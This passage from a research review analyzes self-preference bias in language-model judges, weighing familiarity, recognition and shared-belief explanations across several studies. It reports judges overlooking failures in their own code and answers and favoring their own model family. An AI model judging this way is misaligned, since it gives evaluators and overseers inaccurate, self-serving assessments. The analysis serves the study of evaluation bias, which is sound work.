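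The perplexity analysis leaves out GPT-4, the judge with the strongest self-preference, because its perplexities weren't available. Of the six judges included, only Vicuna-13B and Koala-13B clearly favored their own answers. The other four had little or no self-preference to explain, so it isn't surprising that they treated their own text much like anyone else's. A similar problem affects Chae and colleagues' conclusion that familiarity is not a substantial cause in their experiment, because self-preference there was no longer significant after they controlled for quality and each judge's severity.

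Vicuna-7B and oasst-pythia don't fit the familiarity explanation well. Both rated low-perplexity text higher than people did, and both assigned lower perplexity to their own answers. They should therefore have favored their own answers, but they didn't.

The bias measure may hide weak models' self-preference, because it depends on how good the judge's answers are. Suppose an unbiased judge compares 100 of its own answers with a weaker model's. Its answer is clearly better in 70 comparisons, and it picks the better answer in 95% of them. Its answer is slightly better in 18 and slightly worse in 12, and it judges 60% of these close cases correctly. It then agrees with people on 88% of the comparisons where they prefer its answer, but on only 60% of those where they prefer the other model's. The difference gives a bias of 0.28. An unbiased weak model in the reverse position would score −0.28.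 Strong models can therefore look biased toward themselves, and weak models against themselves, because a strong model's losses and a weak model's wins tend to be close.

A judge can also score highly on this measure by relying on how often the stronger model wins. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of the comparisons with a clear winner. Suppose a judge's assessment of two answers identifies the better one 80% of the time, and GPT-4's answers are recognizable by their polish and detail. The judge will be right more often by always picking the polished answer than by following its assessment. Even when its assessment favors the rival, the odds are almost two to one that GPT-4's answer is better. If GPT-4 judged this way, its bias would be 1, the maximum. A judge from another company could make the same choices without preferring its own text.

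GPT-4's actual votes are compatible with something like this. It picked its own answer in 2,012 of the 2,238 comparisons, or 89.9%, only about 2 points more often than people picked GPT-4's answer. It agreed with people much less when they preferred the other answer, but there were few such comparisons, and another judge might have made the same mistakes. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* includes the Arena study among those that compare verdicts with an independent standard but don't separate self-preference from ordinary judging error. A simple check would be to have other judges vote on the same 2,238 comparisons and count how often they side with GPT-4 against people.

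Binning by perplexity doesn't remove the influence of quality, because two pairs in the same bin can still differ in correctness, clarity and length. Length is a particular concern because a model can often predict the later parts of a long answer more easily than the beginning, which lowers the average perplexity. A judge that favors long answers could therefore seem to favor predictable ones.

Comparing the judge with people helps, but people's votes are noisy. If some users vote carelessly, their votes will depend less on every feature of a good answer, including any that correlate with low perplexity. A more consistent judge would then seem to overvalue low perplexity even if it used the same standards as people.

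Authorship could also have a modest effect despite the close match between the judge's own text and other text within each bin. If a bin held 200 comparisons with the judge's own answers, the standard error of their win rate would be about 3.5 points near 50%. Recognition could therefore raise that win rate by a few points without showing in the plots.

The evidence is better for the more general claim that models favor certain text regardless of who wrote it. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, for example, found that models share a preference for model-written descriptions over human ones, with no detectable extra preference for their own. But that result doesn't show that low perplexity causes the preference.

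### When the right answer is also the predictable one

In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested judges on multiple-choice questions with an answer key, which should help separate bias from differences in answer quality. Professionals had translated the questions from English into 14 other languages. The judge chose between a correct and an incorrect answer, one in English and the other in another language, with instructions to ignore the language. When the question was in English, most judges still leaned toward the English answer. The researchers examined whether this was because English text has lower perplexity.

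M-Prometheus-14B is a model designed to judge text in many languages. When it compared English and Chinese answers, the correlation between the difference in perplexity and the strength of its preference was about −0.3 to −0.4. The familiarity explanation predicts a negative correlation, but one this size accounts for only 9% to 16% of the variation in preference. At the same difference in perplexity, the judge also leaned more toward an English answer when the alternative was in Chinese than when both answers were in English.

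The researchers then tried to predict the judge's preference from perplexity alone, and from perplexity and language together. Adding language improved the prediction most for languages with little training data, such as Yoruba, and much less for Chinese. A judge may find a language unfamiliar in ways that perplexity doesn't capture, or perplexity may be a poor measure across languages. Models often split words in rarer languages into more tokens, so an average per token doesn't mean the same thing in Yoruba as in English. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that noise in their perplexity measurements could exaggerate the separate effect of language.

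Their method also removes much of the style that might make a judge's own text familiar. They collected the judge's natural reply to each question, then had GPT-4.1 rewrite the two answers in the style of that reply. They calculated perplexity only on the words that carried the answer. This makes the perplexities more comparable, but the study therefore mainly tests whether the judge prefers predictable *content*.

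When a judge evaluates content, a link between perplexity and preference can come from knowledge rather than bias. A judge that has learned the capital of Australia will assign a higher probability to "Canberra" than to "Sydney" and will also correctly prefer it. On questions where the judge hasn't learned the answer, both the difference in perplexity and the preference should be smaller. Knowledge alone could therefore produce a negative correlation between perplexity and preference, even with a perfect answer key. To find a bias, researchers need to check whether the judge makes more errors in favor of predictable text than against it.

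### Testing both explanations on the same judges

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) study these errors in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. Twelve models answered the same prompts, and each then judged the answers of all twelve, checking one answer against one criterion at a time. In IFEval, the criteria are instructions that a program can check, such as not using commas. In LiveCodeBench, they are 5,685 tests for 177 programming problems, and the judge must decide whether the code passes each one. The third benchmark, HealthBench, has more subjective criteria for medical conversations, and the study uses the majority verdict of five large models as the standard.

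For each judge J and each model G that wrote answers, let O(J, G) be the share of the criteria that G's answers fail but J marks as met. The researchers divide this rate for the judge's own answers by its average for unrelated models:

$$\text{HSPP ratio}(J) = \frac{O(J, J)}{\text{average of } O(J, G) \text{ over unrelated models } G}$$

HSPP ("harmful self-preference propensity") is the ratio of how often a judge overlooks failures in its own answers to how often, on average, it overlooks them in answers from models outside its family. A ratio of 2 means it overlooks its own failures twice as often. A ratio of 1 means the two rates are equal, so a judge that is equally lenient to everyone also gets a 1. The table gives some examples.

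| Judge and benchmark | Own failures marked as met | Unrelated models' failures marked as met | HSPP ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, LiveCodeBench | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.15 |
| GPT-oss-120B, LiveCodeBench | 19.9% | 3.3% | 5.97 |
| Gemma 3 4B, LiveCodeBench | 13.9% | 9.0% | 1.54 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, LiveCodeBench | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.34 |
| Qwen 3 235B, LiveCodeBench | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.83 |
| Gemma 3 4B, IFEval | 98.6% | 95.8% | 1.03 |
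| Llama 4 Maverick, HealthBench | 17.0% | 24.1% | 0.71 |

The ratio can be misleading when the rates are very low or very high. On LiveCodeBench, Maverick has a lower ratio than Gemma 3 4B, but its two rates differ by 20 points, while Gemma's differ by 5. On IFEval, Gemma 3 4B accepts nearly all failed outputs, regardless of source, so its ratio could not exceed 1.04 even if it accepted all of its own failed outputs.

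On LiveCodeBench, eight of the twelve judges had ratios significantly above 1. On IFEval, eleven had ratios above 1, but Pombal and colleagues count only two as significant. On HealthBench, six had ratios significantly above 1 and four had ratios significantly below it. After adjusting for each judge's general leniency, GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 points too many out of 100 there, and Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9 too many.

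GPT-5's code fails few tests, and the failures that remain are hard to spot, which partly explains its ratio of 20. When the researchers counted only tests that code from both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed, the ratio of GPT-5's errors on its own code to its errors on Claude's was 5.45. The effect is still strong, but GPT-5 may just be repeating the misunderstandings that led to its faulty code.

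### Matching answers on perplexity

Pombal and colleagues then tested the familiarity and recognition explanations on the nine open-weight judges, which again leaves out GPT-5, the judge with the strongest self-preference. For each judge, they sorted the answers of all twelve models into four equal groups by perplexity and recalculated the ratio in each group. If familiarity explains self-preference, the ratio should be close to 1 when the judge's own answers are compared with other models' equally predictable answers.

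Only the group with the lowest perplexity gives usable results, because few of the judges' own answers fell into the other three. For LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 17.63 in the third group, with a 95% interval from 0 to 44, and 0 in the fourth. In the lowest group, the ratios were as follows:

| Benchmark | HSPP ratio in the lowest-perplexity group | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 1.48 | 1.10 to 2.61 |
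| HealthBench | 1.03 | 1.01 to 1.06 |
| IFEval | 0.94 | 0.89 to 1.03 |

Pombal and colleagues take the results for LiveCodeBench and HealthBench as evidence against the idea that controlling for perplexity removes self-preference. To see what the control changed, we need the same nine judges' ratios without it, which we can estimate roughly from the paper's error counts. On LiveCodeBench, the nine judges' overall ratio is between about 1.2 and 1.8, depending on whether we average their rates, pool their errors or average their ratios. The ratio of 1.48 in the lowest-perplexity group falls within this range, so there is no sign that matching on perplexity reduced self-preference.

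On HealthBench, the nine judges' ratios average almost exactly 1 even without the control, because some judges favor their own answers and others are harsher on them. There is hardly any overall self-preference for perplexity to explain, so the 1.03 is weak evidence against the familiarity explanation.

On IFEval, the overall ratio is about 1.1, and it falls to 0.94 among the most predictable answers, as the familiarity explanation predicts. But the nine judges' own answers failed only 838 criteria on IFEval, compared with 16,405 on LiveCodeBench. Several judges also accepted most failures regardless of which model wrote the answer, so their ratios could not rise far above 1.

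The matching is also coarse. Each group contains a quarter of all the answers, while a judge's own answers make up only one-twelfth. If a judge finds its own answers the most predictable, they will cluster at the low end of the first group, with lower perplexity than the other models' answers there. This difference could partly explain the remaining ratio of 1.48 on LiveCodeBench. Pairing each of the judge's answers with another model's answer of nearly equal perplexity would be a stricter test, although some answers might have no close match.

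Length could also matter. Across all twelve judges, the ratio on LiveCodeBench was 0.90 for the shortest quarter of each judge's own answers and 5.32 for the longest quarter. Long programs are probably harder to check, and the perplexity analysis doesn't control for length.

### Answers the judge says it wrote

To test the recognition explanation, Pombal and colleagues asked each of the nine judges whether it had written each answer. They then split each judge's own answers into those it labeled as its own and those it didn't.

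| Benchmark | Own answers the judge claimed | Own answers the judge did not claim |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 1.88 (1.75 to 2.02) | 0.72 (0.67 to 0.78) |
| HealthBench | 1.01 (0.99 to 1.03) | 0.78 (0.67 to 0.94) |
| IFEval | 1.16 (1.06 to 1.29) | 1.09 (0.99 to 1.21) |

The difference on LiveCodeBench is large. Judges were lenient toward their own code when they claimed it as theirs, and harsher on it than on other models' code when they didn't. Pombal and colleagues see this as support for the recognition explanation. The result is also hard to explain by familiarity alone, because a judge's own code will usually be fairly predictable to it even when the judge doesn't claim it. On IFEval, the two intervals overlap, so the difference between claimed and unclaimed outputs shows little there.

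But the quality heuristic could produce the whole difference on LiveCodeBench if the judges claimed code as their own because they thought it was good. In an invented example, a judge finds half of its own faulty programs convincing. It wrongly marks as passed 60% of the tests that the convincing programs fail, and 23% of the tests that the unconvincing ones fail. For other models' programs, the average is 32%. If the judge claims only the convincing programs, the ratio of its error rate to that average is 60/32, or 1.88, for the programs it claims and 23/32, or 0.72, for the rest. These ratios match the observed ones, although the judge never recognized its own code. It overlooked the faults in some programs, which led it both to overrate them and to claim them.

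A tendency to say yes could have a similar effect. The judge answers yes or no to both "did you write this?" and "does this meet the criterion?", so anything that makes it more likely to say yes will increase both authorship claims and false passes. Particular answers could have this effect on a judge. Combining results across judges could also link the two, if the judges that claim to have written the most answers are also the most lenient.

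Checking the answers that a judge wrongly claims as its own could rule out an extra advantage for true authorship, but it couldn't show whether the judge's belief about authorship affects its verdict or the other way round. If the quality heuristic explains the split, a judge should overlook about as many failures in other models' code that it claims as in its own claimed code. The recognition explanation could also allow this result, since a judge that mistakes another model's code for its own should favor that code too.

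The same data could test the effect of familiarity alone better if researchers sorted the judges' own answers by both perplexity and whether the judge claimed to have written them. The unclaimed answers might simply be less predictable. If judges still treated claimed and unclaimed answers of equal perplexity differently, perplexity could not explain the difference. If the difference disappeared, knowing which answers a judge claimed would not improve predictions of its verdicts beyond what perplexity already provides.

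## What happens when answers are reworded

The answers a judge labels as its own may differ from its other answers in many ways, so comparing the two groups can't show which difference affects the verdict. Rewording one answer and running the judge again gives a closer comparison. Mahbub and Feng tried this on questions with an answer key. They expected a judge to favor its own answer less if rewording made the answer harder to recognize.

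### The reading test

The questions came from QuALITY, a multiple-choice reading test. Its passages are mostly stories and magazine articles and average about 4,200 words. Five models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-4-Scout, Llama-4-Maverick and DeepSeek-V3) answered 2,086 questions, choosing one of four options and giving a short reason for each. Each model then judged its own answers against those of the others, with the passage available.

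Feng (2025), in *Self-Preference Undermines LM Evaluation*, gives an example in which the judge has to choose the correct answer to a question about how a ship found its way through an alien cosmos. One answer is that the crew calculated the route, and the reason given for it mentions their efforts to plot a course. The other is that they sighted alien stars.

Mahbub and Feng kept only the pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer, so every vote was either right or wrong. But this meant the two answers in a pair always gave different options, so a judge that voted for its own wording was also voting for its own option.

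DeepSeek-V3 chose its own answer in 73% of its comparisons, although its answer was correct in only 66% of them. The weaker models chose their own answers less often than those answers were correct. The three larger judges were more accurate overall, but their accuracy fell sharply when their own answer was wrong.

In a separate conversation, the researchers asked each judge which of the two answers it had written. Across 6,669 cases where the judge's own answer was wrong, claiming that answer had a correlation of 0.63 with voting for it. If judges claimed their own answer half the time and voted for it half the time, this correlation would mean the two replies matched in about 82% of cases.

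Mahbub and Feng see the correlation as support for the recognition explanation, but the judge's assessment of which option is right could also produce it. A judge that still rates "the crew calculated the route" as correct will vote for the answer that says so. When asked which answer it wrote, it can pick the same one because it would have chosen that option. This method works well because only one answer in each pair has the option the judge originally chose. But the judge has to decide which option is right before it can identify its answer this way, and that decision already determines its vote.

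### Replacing two words

For the first rewording, Llama-3.3-70B, which was not one of the judges, picked two words in the judge's answer and suggested synonyms. It had to avoid very common words and words that appeared in the question. The rival's answer stayed the same.

After this small change, the judges recognized their own answers less often, and recognition dropped more for the stronger judges. They also voted less often for their own wrong answers. Mahbub and Feng repeated the test with four more judges, and the table shows the results. The first two columns are 100% minus the paper's reported accuracy for cases where the judge's answer was wrong.

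| Judge | Votes for own wrong answer, original | Votes for own wrong answer, synonyms | Recognition, original | Recognition, synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 73.2% | 66.5% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
| Kimi-K2 | 71.2% | 67.8% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 71.7% | 68.6% | 76.2% | 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 39.4% | 36.1% | 46.2% | 42.8% |

Harmful self-preference and recognition both fell for all four judges, as the recognition explanation predicts. But the size of one drop is a poor guide to the size of the other. Mistral's harmful self-preference fell the most, by 6.7 points, while its recognition fell by only 1.2.

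Mistral's results are also hard to explain by recognition. It correctly identified its own answer only 8.3% of the time, yet it voted for its own answer in 73.2% of the cases where that answer was wrong. The recognition score may include cases where its answer was right, and position bias may partly explain why the score is low. Still, it is hard to see how recognition could have led Mistral to favor its own answers when it so rarely identified them.

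The synonyms could also have made the judges' votes more random. A judge that votes for its own wrong answer 70% of the time would then move toward 50%, which would look like a weaker preference for itself. More random votes can't explain the result for GLM-4.5-Air, which started below 50% and fell further.

### Did the synonyms make the answers worse?

A clumsy synonym could lower a judge's opinion of an answer whoever wrote it. Mahbub and Feng checked for this in three ways:

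- **Third-party judges.** Each judge also compared pairs written by two other models, with and without the synonyms. The change affected all of the judges significantly more when the reworded answer was their own.
- **A stronger model.** OpenAI's o3, standing in for a human rater, found little difference in quality between the original and reworded answers.
- **People.** Thirty annotators compared the original and reworded versions of 500 answers. Five people rated each pair without knowing which version was which, and their 2,500 judgments showed no significant preference.

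The human study was probably large enough to detect a preference of more than 4 or 5 percentage points for the original versions. Together, the checks make it unlikely that a loss of quality explains most of the effect.

Both explanations predict the result of the third-party comparison, although Mahbub and Feng conclude from it that the synonyms work mainly by reducing self-recognition. On the familiarity explanation, the judge that wrote the answer probably found the original words likely, since it chose them. Another judge would have found them less likely, so replacing them with synonyms would reduce the answer's familiarity less for that judge.

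Suppose two tokens in a 40-token answer are each replaced with a single-token synonym. For the judge that wrote the answer, each replacement lowers the token's probability from 0.5 to 0.01. The two replacements add 7.8 nats of surprise, which raises the perplexity of the whole answer by about 22%. For a third-party judge, each replacement lowers the probability from 0.2 to 0.02, and the perplexity rises by only about 12%. The judge that wrote the answer would therefore react more strongly even if it could not identify the answer's author.

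Mahbub and Feng took the idea for the experiment from detectors of machine-written text that make small changes to a text and measure how much its perplexity changes for a particular model. A large change suggests that the model wrote the text. But Mahbub and Feng didn't measure perplexity in any of their experiments, so the size of the change in this one is unknown.

They also replaced words in the judges' *correct* answers. Across right and wrong answers combined, accuracy rose for six of the nine judges but fell by 2.8% for DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3 became more accurate where its own answer was wrong, so it must have stopped voting for some of its own correct answers. Both explanations predict this, because rewording can make a correct answer less familiar or recognizable, just as it can an incorrect one.

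### Restyled code

Mahbub and Feng ran a similar test on programs from MBPP+, the set of short Python tasks. The judges were Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B, and each compared its own faulty programs with working ones by six other models. Qwen3-Coder-480B rewrote the judge's program in a different style, for example by turning a step-by-step loop into a more compact expression, but left the comments unchanged. The researchers discarded the 2% of rewritten programs whose output differed from the original's on any test case.

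After rewording, judges voted for their own faulty program less often in 8 of the 12 pairings of judge and rival, and equally often in the other 4. Recognition fell in 7 pairings. The table shows half of the 12 pairings.

| Judge and rival | Votes for own faulty code, original | Votes for own faulty code, restyled | Recognition, original | Recognition, restyled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 77.3% | 45.5% | 13.6% | 14.3% |
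| Llama-3.3-70B, Gemma-2 2B | 85.7% | 64.3% | 35.7% | 30.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, Phi-3.5 Mini | 86.7% | 86.7% | 33.3% | 20.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 74.3% | 64.7% | 42.9% | 32.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, GPT-4o | 62.8% | 62.8% | 25.6% | 17.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, Mistral 7B | 77.8% | 77.8% | 33.3% | 55.6% |

Across all 12 pairings, the change in votes after restyling had almost no correlation with the change in recognition (about 0.01). If restyling reduced self-preference by hiding authorship, that correlation should be clearly positive. The largest change in votes, 32 points, came in a pairing where recognition barely moved. In the pairing with Phi-3.5 Mini, recognition fell by 13 points and the votes stayed the same.

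Some of the percentages seem to come from as few as six programs, so chance could hide a real relationship. The rewriting could also have made the faults easier to see. The output checks show that the restyled programs still do the same thing, but they don't test whether the programs are equally readable or convincing. Third-party judges helped to test this for the synonyms, and a similar comparison would be useful for code.

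### The rival's answer in the judge's words

The synonyms left most of the judge's style in place. To remove more of the difference in style, Mahbub and Feng used judge paraphrasing, in which the judge rewrites its rival's answer without changing the meaning.

After the rewording, the judges identified their own answers more often than before and voted more often for their own wrong ones. The familiarity explanation predicts that rewording will weaken self-preference, and so does the recognition explanation if judges recognize themselves by style.

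Mahbub and Feng infer that a judge relies on content once the difference in style is gone. It then picks the answer it agrees with and identifies that answer as its own. They call this "shared belief".

This explains why self-preference survived the paraphrasing, but not why it grew. If familiar style had been adding to the judge's preference for its own answers, removing the difference in style should have left a smaller preference, based on belief alone. One possible explanation is that style and belief compete to decide each vote.

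In a hypothetical example, the judge answered 100 questions wrongly. It votes based on wording for 40 of them and based on belief for the other 60. It picks its own answer in 70% of the votes based on wording and 80% of the votes based on belief.

- **Original answers:** the judge votes for itself 28 times because of wording and 48 times because of belief, for a total of 76.
- **Synonyms in the judge's answer:** wording now favors each answer equally often, so the total falls to 20 + 48 = 68.
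- **Rival's answer paraphrased by the judge:** wording no longer distinguishes the answers, so belief decides all 100 votes, and the judge votes for itself 80 times.

The judge in this example prefers its own style, but its self-preference increases when the difference in style disappears. The paraphrasing result therefore counts against style being the only cause of self-preference, whether through familiarity or recognition, but style may still contribute.

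The paraphrases might also have been worse than the original answers. A judge that misread the passage has to restate an argument it thinks is wrong, and might leave out the detail that made the argument convincing. Mahbub and Feng report quality checks for the synonyms but not for the paraphrases. Third-party judges could test for this by comparing the rival's original answer with the paraphrase.

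It is also uncertain whether the paraphrases were more predictable to the judge than the rival's original answers, as the familiarity prediction assumes. Paraphrasing can replace a common phrase with a rarer one. The content may also be surprising in any wording. For example, a mention of alien stars is unlikely where the judge predicts text about calculating a route. But familiarity alone could explain the increase in self-preference only if the paraphrases were less predictable to the judge than the originals. Only measuring the judge's perplexity on both versions could settle this.

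### Shared belief as a third explanation

Shared belief can be written as a causal chain like those for the other two explanations:

- **Shared belief:** the judge holds a view → its answer expresses that view → as a judge it still holds the view, so it agrees with the answer and rates it highly.

If shared belief explained the preference, a judge should favor a rival's answer as much as its own when the rival chose the same option for similar reasons. Rewording also shouldn't matter as long as the meaning stays the same, so shared belief can't explain why swapping in two synonyms changed the judges' votes.

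Mahbub and Feng describe shared belief as a deeper level of self-recognition, in which the judge identifies its answer by the opinion in it. But a judge can agree with an answer without recognizing it as its own. Mahbub and Feng ask the judge "which answer is correct", so any judge that believes the wrong option is correct has to vote for it. They acknowledge that eliminating this kind of self-preference would mean separating a judge's verdicts from its beliefs about what is correct.

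*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* identifies the same problem in an experiment by Tan and colleagues (2024). Four models answered questions using two passages, one retrieved from a collection of documents and one written by a model. They relied more on the generated passage when they had written it themselves. But a passage that a model writes to answer a question contains the answer it would already give, so the experiment can't separate a preference for its own text from a preference for text it agrees with. *A Shared Taste* instead compared descriptions based on the same facts and detected no preference for a model's own text.

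That contrast is what shared belief predicts, although the two experiments differ in their tasks and in most of their models.

A judge's beliefs can also influence its verdicts on questions with no answer key. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, each medical judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked the same answer, even though authorship was hidden. Qwen's answers came first in fewer than 1% of all judgments, but Qwen ranked them higher than the other judges did. The paper suggests that judges may favor their own style or the kinds of evidence their answers use. A preference for certain evidence would persist after any rewording that kept the evidence.

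### Swapping the reasons

To test whether style or belief has more influence, Mahbub and Feng had the judge and its rival each write a reason for the other's option. The judge then chose between the option it had originally picked, now with the rival's reasoning, and the option it had rejected, now with its own reasoning. As before, the test used questions the judge had answered wrongly.

The three stronger judges became more likely to choose the rival's correct option when they had written the reason for it themselves, though in most cases they kept their original choice. The two weaker judges instead chose their original wrong option more often when the rival had written the reason. Mahbub and Feng conclude that the stronger models are better at recognizing themselves and prefer their own writing even when it argues against their original choice.

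The quality of the reasoning could explain both results across all five judges. Stronger models probably write more convincing reasons, so a strong judge would favor its own reasoning over a weaker rival's, while a weak judge would favor a stronger rival's. Third-party judges could test this too. If they also favored the stronger model's reasons in the swapped pairs, the result would provide little evidence about recognition or familiarity.

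The swap also changes more than style. A judge writing in support of the correct option might find new evidence for it in the passage. A test of style alone would keep the rival's evidence and have the judge put it into its own words. Judge paraphrasing is close to this, and it made the judges less willing to choose the correct option. This suggests that the stronger judges changed their minds in the swap because of the content of the reasons rather than their style.

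### Rewriting both answers

Chen, Wang and colleagues removed differences in style by having a third model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrite both answers to everyday instructions from AlpacaEval in either an "attractive" or a "humorous" style. The table shows how the DBG score, the gap between a judge's verdicts and the gold judgments, changed in their examples.

| Judge | Rival | New style | DBG score before | DBG score after |
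|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B | Attractive | 18.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | Attractive | 3.3% | 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Humorous | 8.4% | 5.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Humorous | 2.0% | 1.2% |

The scores fell, as both the familiarity and recognition explanations predict when neither answer keeps its original style. They didn't reach zero, and Chen, Wang and colleagues suspect that content explains some of what remained.

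Only the first drop is clearly larger than the uncertainty in the gold judgments. The researchers removed DeepSeek-V3 from the panel of gold judges for this experiment because it had rewritten the answers. With DeepSeek-V3 on the panel, the two Llama models scored 21.6% and 0.4% on their original answers, compared with 18.7% and 3.3% without it. Removing it changed each score by 2.9 points, which is more than any of the other three drops in the table.

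Even the large drop for Llama-3.1-8B may come from better answers rather than a change in style. Suppose this judge can't distinguish good answers from bad ones and picks its own half the time. If its answers are better in 31% of comparisons, its score is 50 minus 31, or 19 points. DeepSeek-V3, a much stronger model, might fix some faults in the answers it rewrites. If the rewritten answers are better in 43% of comparisons, the score falls to 7 points, even though the judge is still guessing.

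To check whether the rewriting preserved meaning, the researchers converted Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's answers, before and after rewriting, into numerical representations of their meaning and plotted them. The two sets overlapped heavily, which suggests the topics stayed the same. But an answer with a corrected mistake would probably appear in almost the same place on the plot as the original.

Self-preference fell here but rose after judge paraphrasing. One reason could be that the answers in the reading test always disagree about which option is correct, while two answers to an everyday instruction often agree on the substance. When they agree and the style has been removed, the judge's own view of the correct answer gives it less reason to prefer either one.

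### The re-test of the reading answers

The Evaluator Quality Baseline from *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* can show whether judges in the reading test favor their own wrong answers more than those of other models. The re-test covered three of the five judges, with more than 2,000 wrong answers for each.

Llama-4-Scout gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 35.3%, 6.5 points more than it gave to wrong answers by other models. The gap ranged from 5.8 to 8.0 points across the four other models. The two small judges instead favored other models' wrong answers, Qwen2.5-7B by 6.5 points and Llama-3.1-8B by 7.6. This fits Mahbub and Feng's finding that harmful self-preference occurs mainly in the larger judges. But the re-test left out Llama-4-Maverick and DeepSeek-V3 as judges, so it covers only one of the three models that showed harmful self-preference.

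The paper presents the re-test as a replication of the experiments with synonyms and paraphrasing, but doesn't report separate results for the original and reworded answers. It therefore can't show whether rewording reduced the part of the preference specific to the judge's own text.

Scout's 6.5 points could also come from shared belief. Each question has three wrong options, and a substitute answer may give a different one from Scout's. Scout might then find its own wrong option more plausible, regardless of where the argument for it came from. The check that used only substitutes with the same wrong answer did not cover the reading test.

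A similar check could use the pairs that Mahbub and Feng left out, in which both models chose the same option. The judge's belief about the right option could not favor either answer, so researchers could ask the judge which one is better argued. If judge paraphrasing reduced self-preference in these pairs, style would be the likely cause. Measuring perplexity and asking the judge which answer it wrote would then help show whether style works through familiarity or recognition.

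## How judges treat text by related models, unrelated models and people

The two explanations predict different treatment of text by other models and by people. Under the familiarity explanation, the bias should weaken gradually as text becomes less predictable to the judge. Text by a model from the judge's own family, trained on much the same data, should be almost as predictable as the judge's own. Text by an unrelated model should be less predictable, and text by a person perhaps less predictable still. Under the recognition explanation, the judge should favor only its own text and text it mistakes for its own. Wataoka and colleagues found that some judges treat their own answers much like equally predictable answers by others, which fits the familiarity explanation.

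### Judges from the same family

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested four families of open models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. For each of 194 prompts, one judge from each family compared the answers from every pair of families in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. No judge scored its own text, so any favoritism was toward another model in its family. If a judge's choice changed with the order, the researchers counted the pair as a tie.

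Awuni and colleagues measured bias by keeping the answers fixed and changing the judge, to see whether a family gets more support from its own judge than from the others. Another measure is how much more support a judge gives its own family than the other three, but this can make a judge look biased just because its family writes better answers. The table shows both measures. Support is the share of comparisons won, with ties counting as half, and the last column is calculated from the published figures.

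| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other judges | Lift (points) | Own judge's support for it, minus that judge's support for other families (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 | 5.6 |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 | 16.0 |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 | 5.7 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 | −0.4 |

Qwen and Yi answers both gain 7.6 points when a judge from their own family rates them. The obvious measure of bias makes Qwen look heavily biased and Yi look fair because it doesn't account for answer quality, and Qwen wrote the best answers while Yi wrote the worst.

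The average lift is 6.7 points. Differences in quality can't easily explain it, because all four judges read the same answers. Two people also labeled 400 of the pairs and agreed on 266, and adding their verdicts to the analysis left the family effect almost unchanged. The size of the lift is less certain than its direction, since it falls to 3.7 points without the Qwen judge. Ties probably also make the lift look smaller than it is, because the judges changed their choice with the order of the answers in 55.4% of pairs.

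The researchers repeated part of the experiment with the smaller model in each family as the judge and found a lift of 6.6 points. These judges read the same answers as the larger ones. The smaller models may have written those answers, which would explain how the larger judges avoided their own text. If so, the smaller judges favored their own answers no more than the larger judges favored those of a related model, which would fit the familiarity explanation better than the recognition explanation.

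Other tests of family bias have mixed results. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used large models to judge feedback written by smaller ones. Compared with the other judges, Gemma and Llama favored their own family by 3.8 and 2.6 points, while Qwen was 2.8 points harsher on its own. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) found no consistent family advantage with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 as judges.

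Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, had three recent models score 90 model-written texts out of 10 for quality of writing. Popov predicted each score from how high the judge's scores were overall and how high the writer's texts scored overall. GPT-6.1 Sol scored its own family's texts 0.34 higher than predicted and Gemini 4 Argon scored its own 0.55 higher, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored its own 0.28 lower. Some of this may reflect how the judges use the scale. A judge that spreads its scores widely will score strong texts higher than predicted, whoever wrote them, because the prediction only adds the judge and writer effects.

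### How much does predictability account for?

Awuni and colleagues also recorded how well each judge predicted the first 400 characters of every answer. The mean log-probability per token was −0.69 for text from the judge's own model family and −1.38 for text from outside it. These correspond to perplexities of about 2 and 4, so text from related models is much more familiar to the judge.

The researchers then used a logistic regression to model the log-odds that an answer wins. With controls for quality, length and style, coming from the judge's model family added 0.299 to an answer's log-odds, which raises its chance of winning an otherwise even comparison from 50% to 57.4%. When they added the judge's relative log-probability for the two answers to the regression, the family coefficient fell to 0.116, which raises the chance only to 52.9%. This 61% drop doesn't mean that familiarity causes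 61% of the family bias.

One reason is that logistic regression coefficients can change when we add a variable unrelated to family. In an invented example, half of all answers are strong, with log-odds of winning of 2, and half are weak, with log-odds of −2. A shared family adds 1 to the log-odds in both cases. If the regression leaves out strength, a shared family raises the average chance of winning from 50% to 61%, which gives a coefficient of only 0.45. Adding strength raises the coefficient to 1, although strength and family are unrelated. A similar increase could have hidden part of the drop that Awuni and colleagues observed.

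A more serious problem is that predictability and approval may have a common cause. Two sibling models may both have learned that a complaint letter should open politely. The judge will then assign high probability to its sibling's polite opening and also approve of it, even if predictability has no effect on approval. Adding log-probability to the regression would still shrink the family coefficient, because answers that follow the shared habit have higher log-probability.

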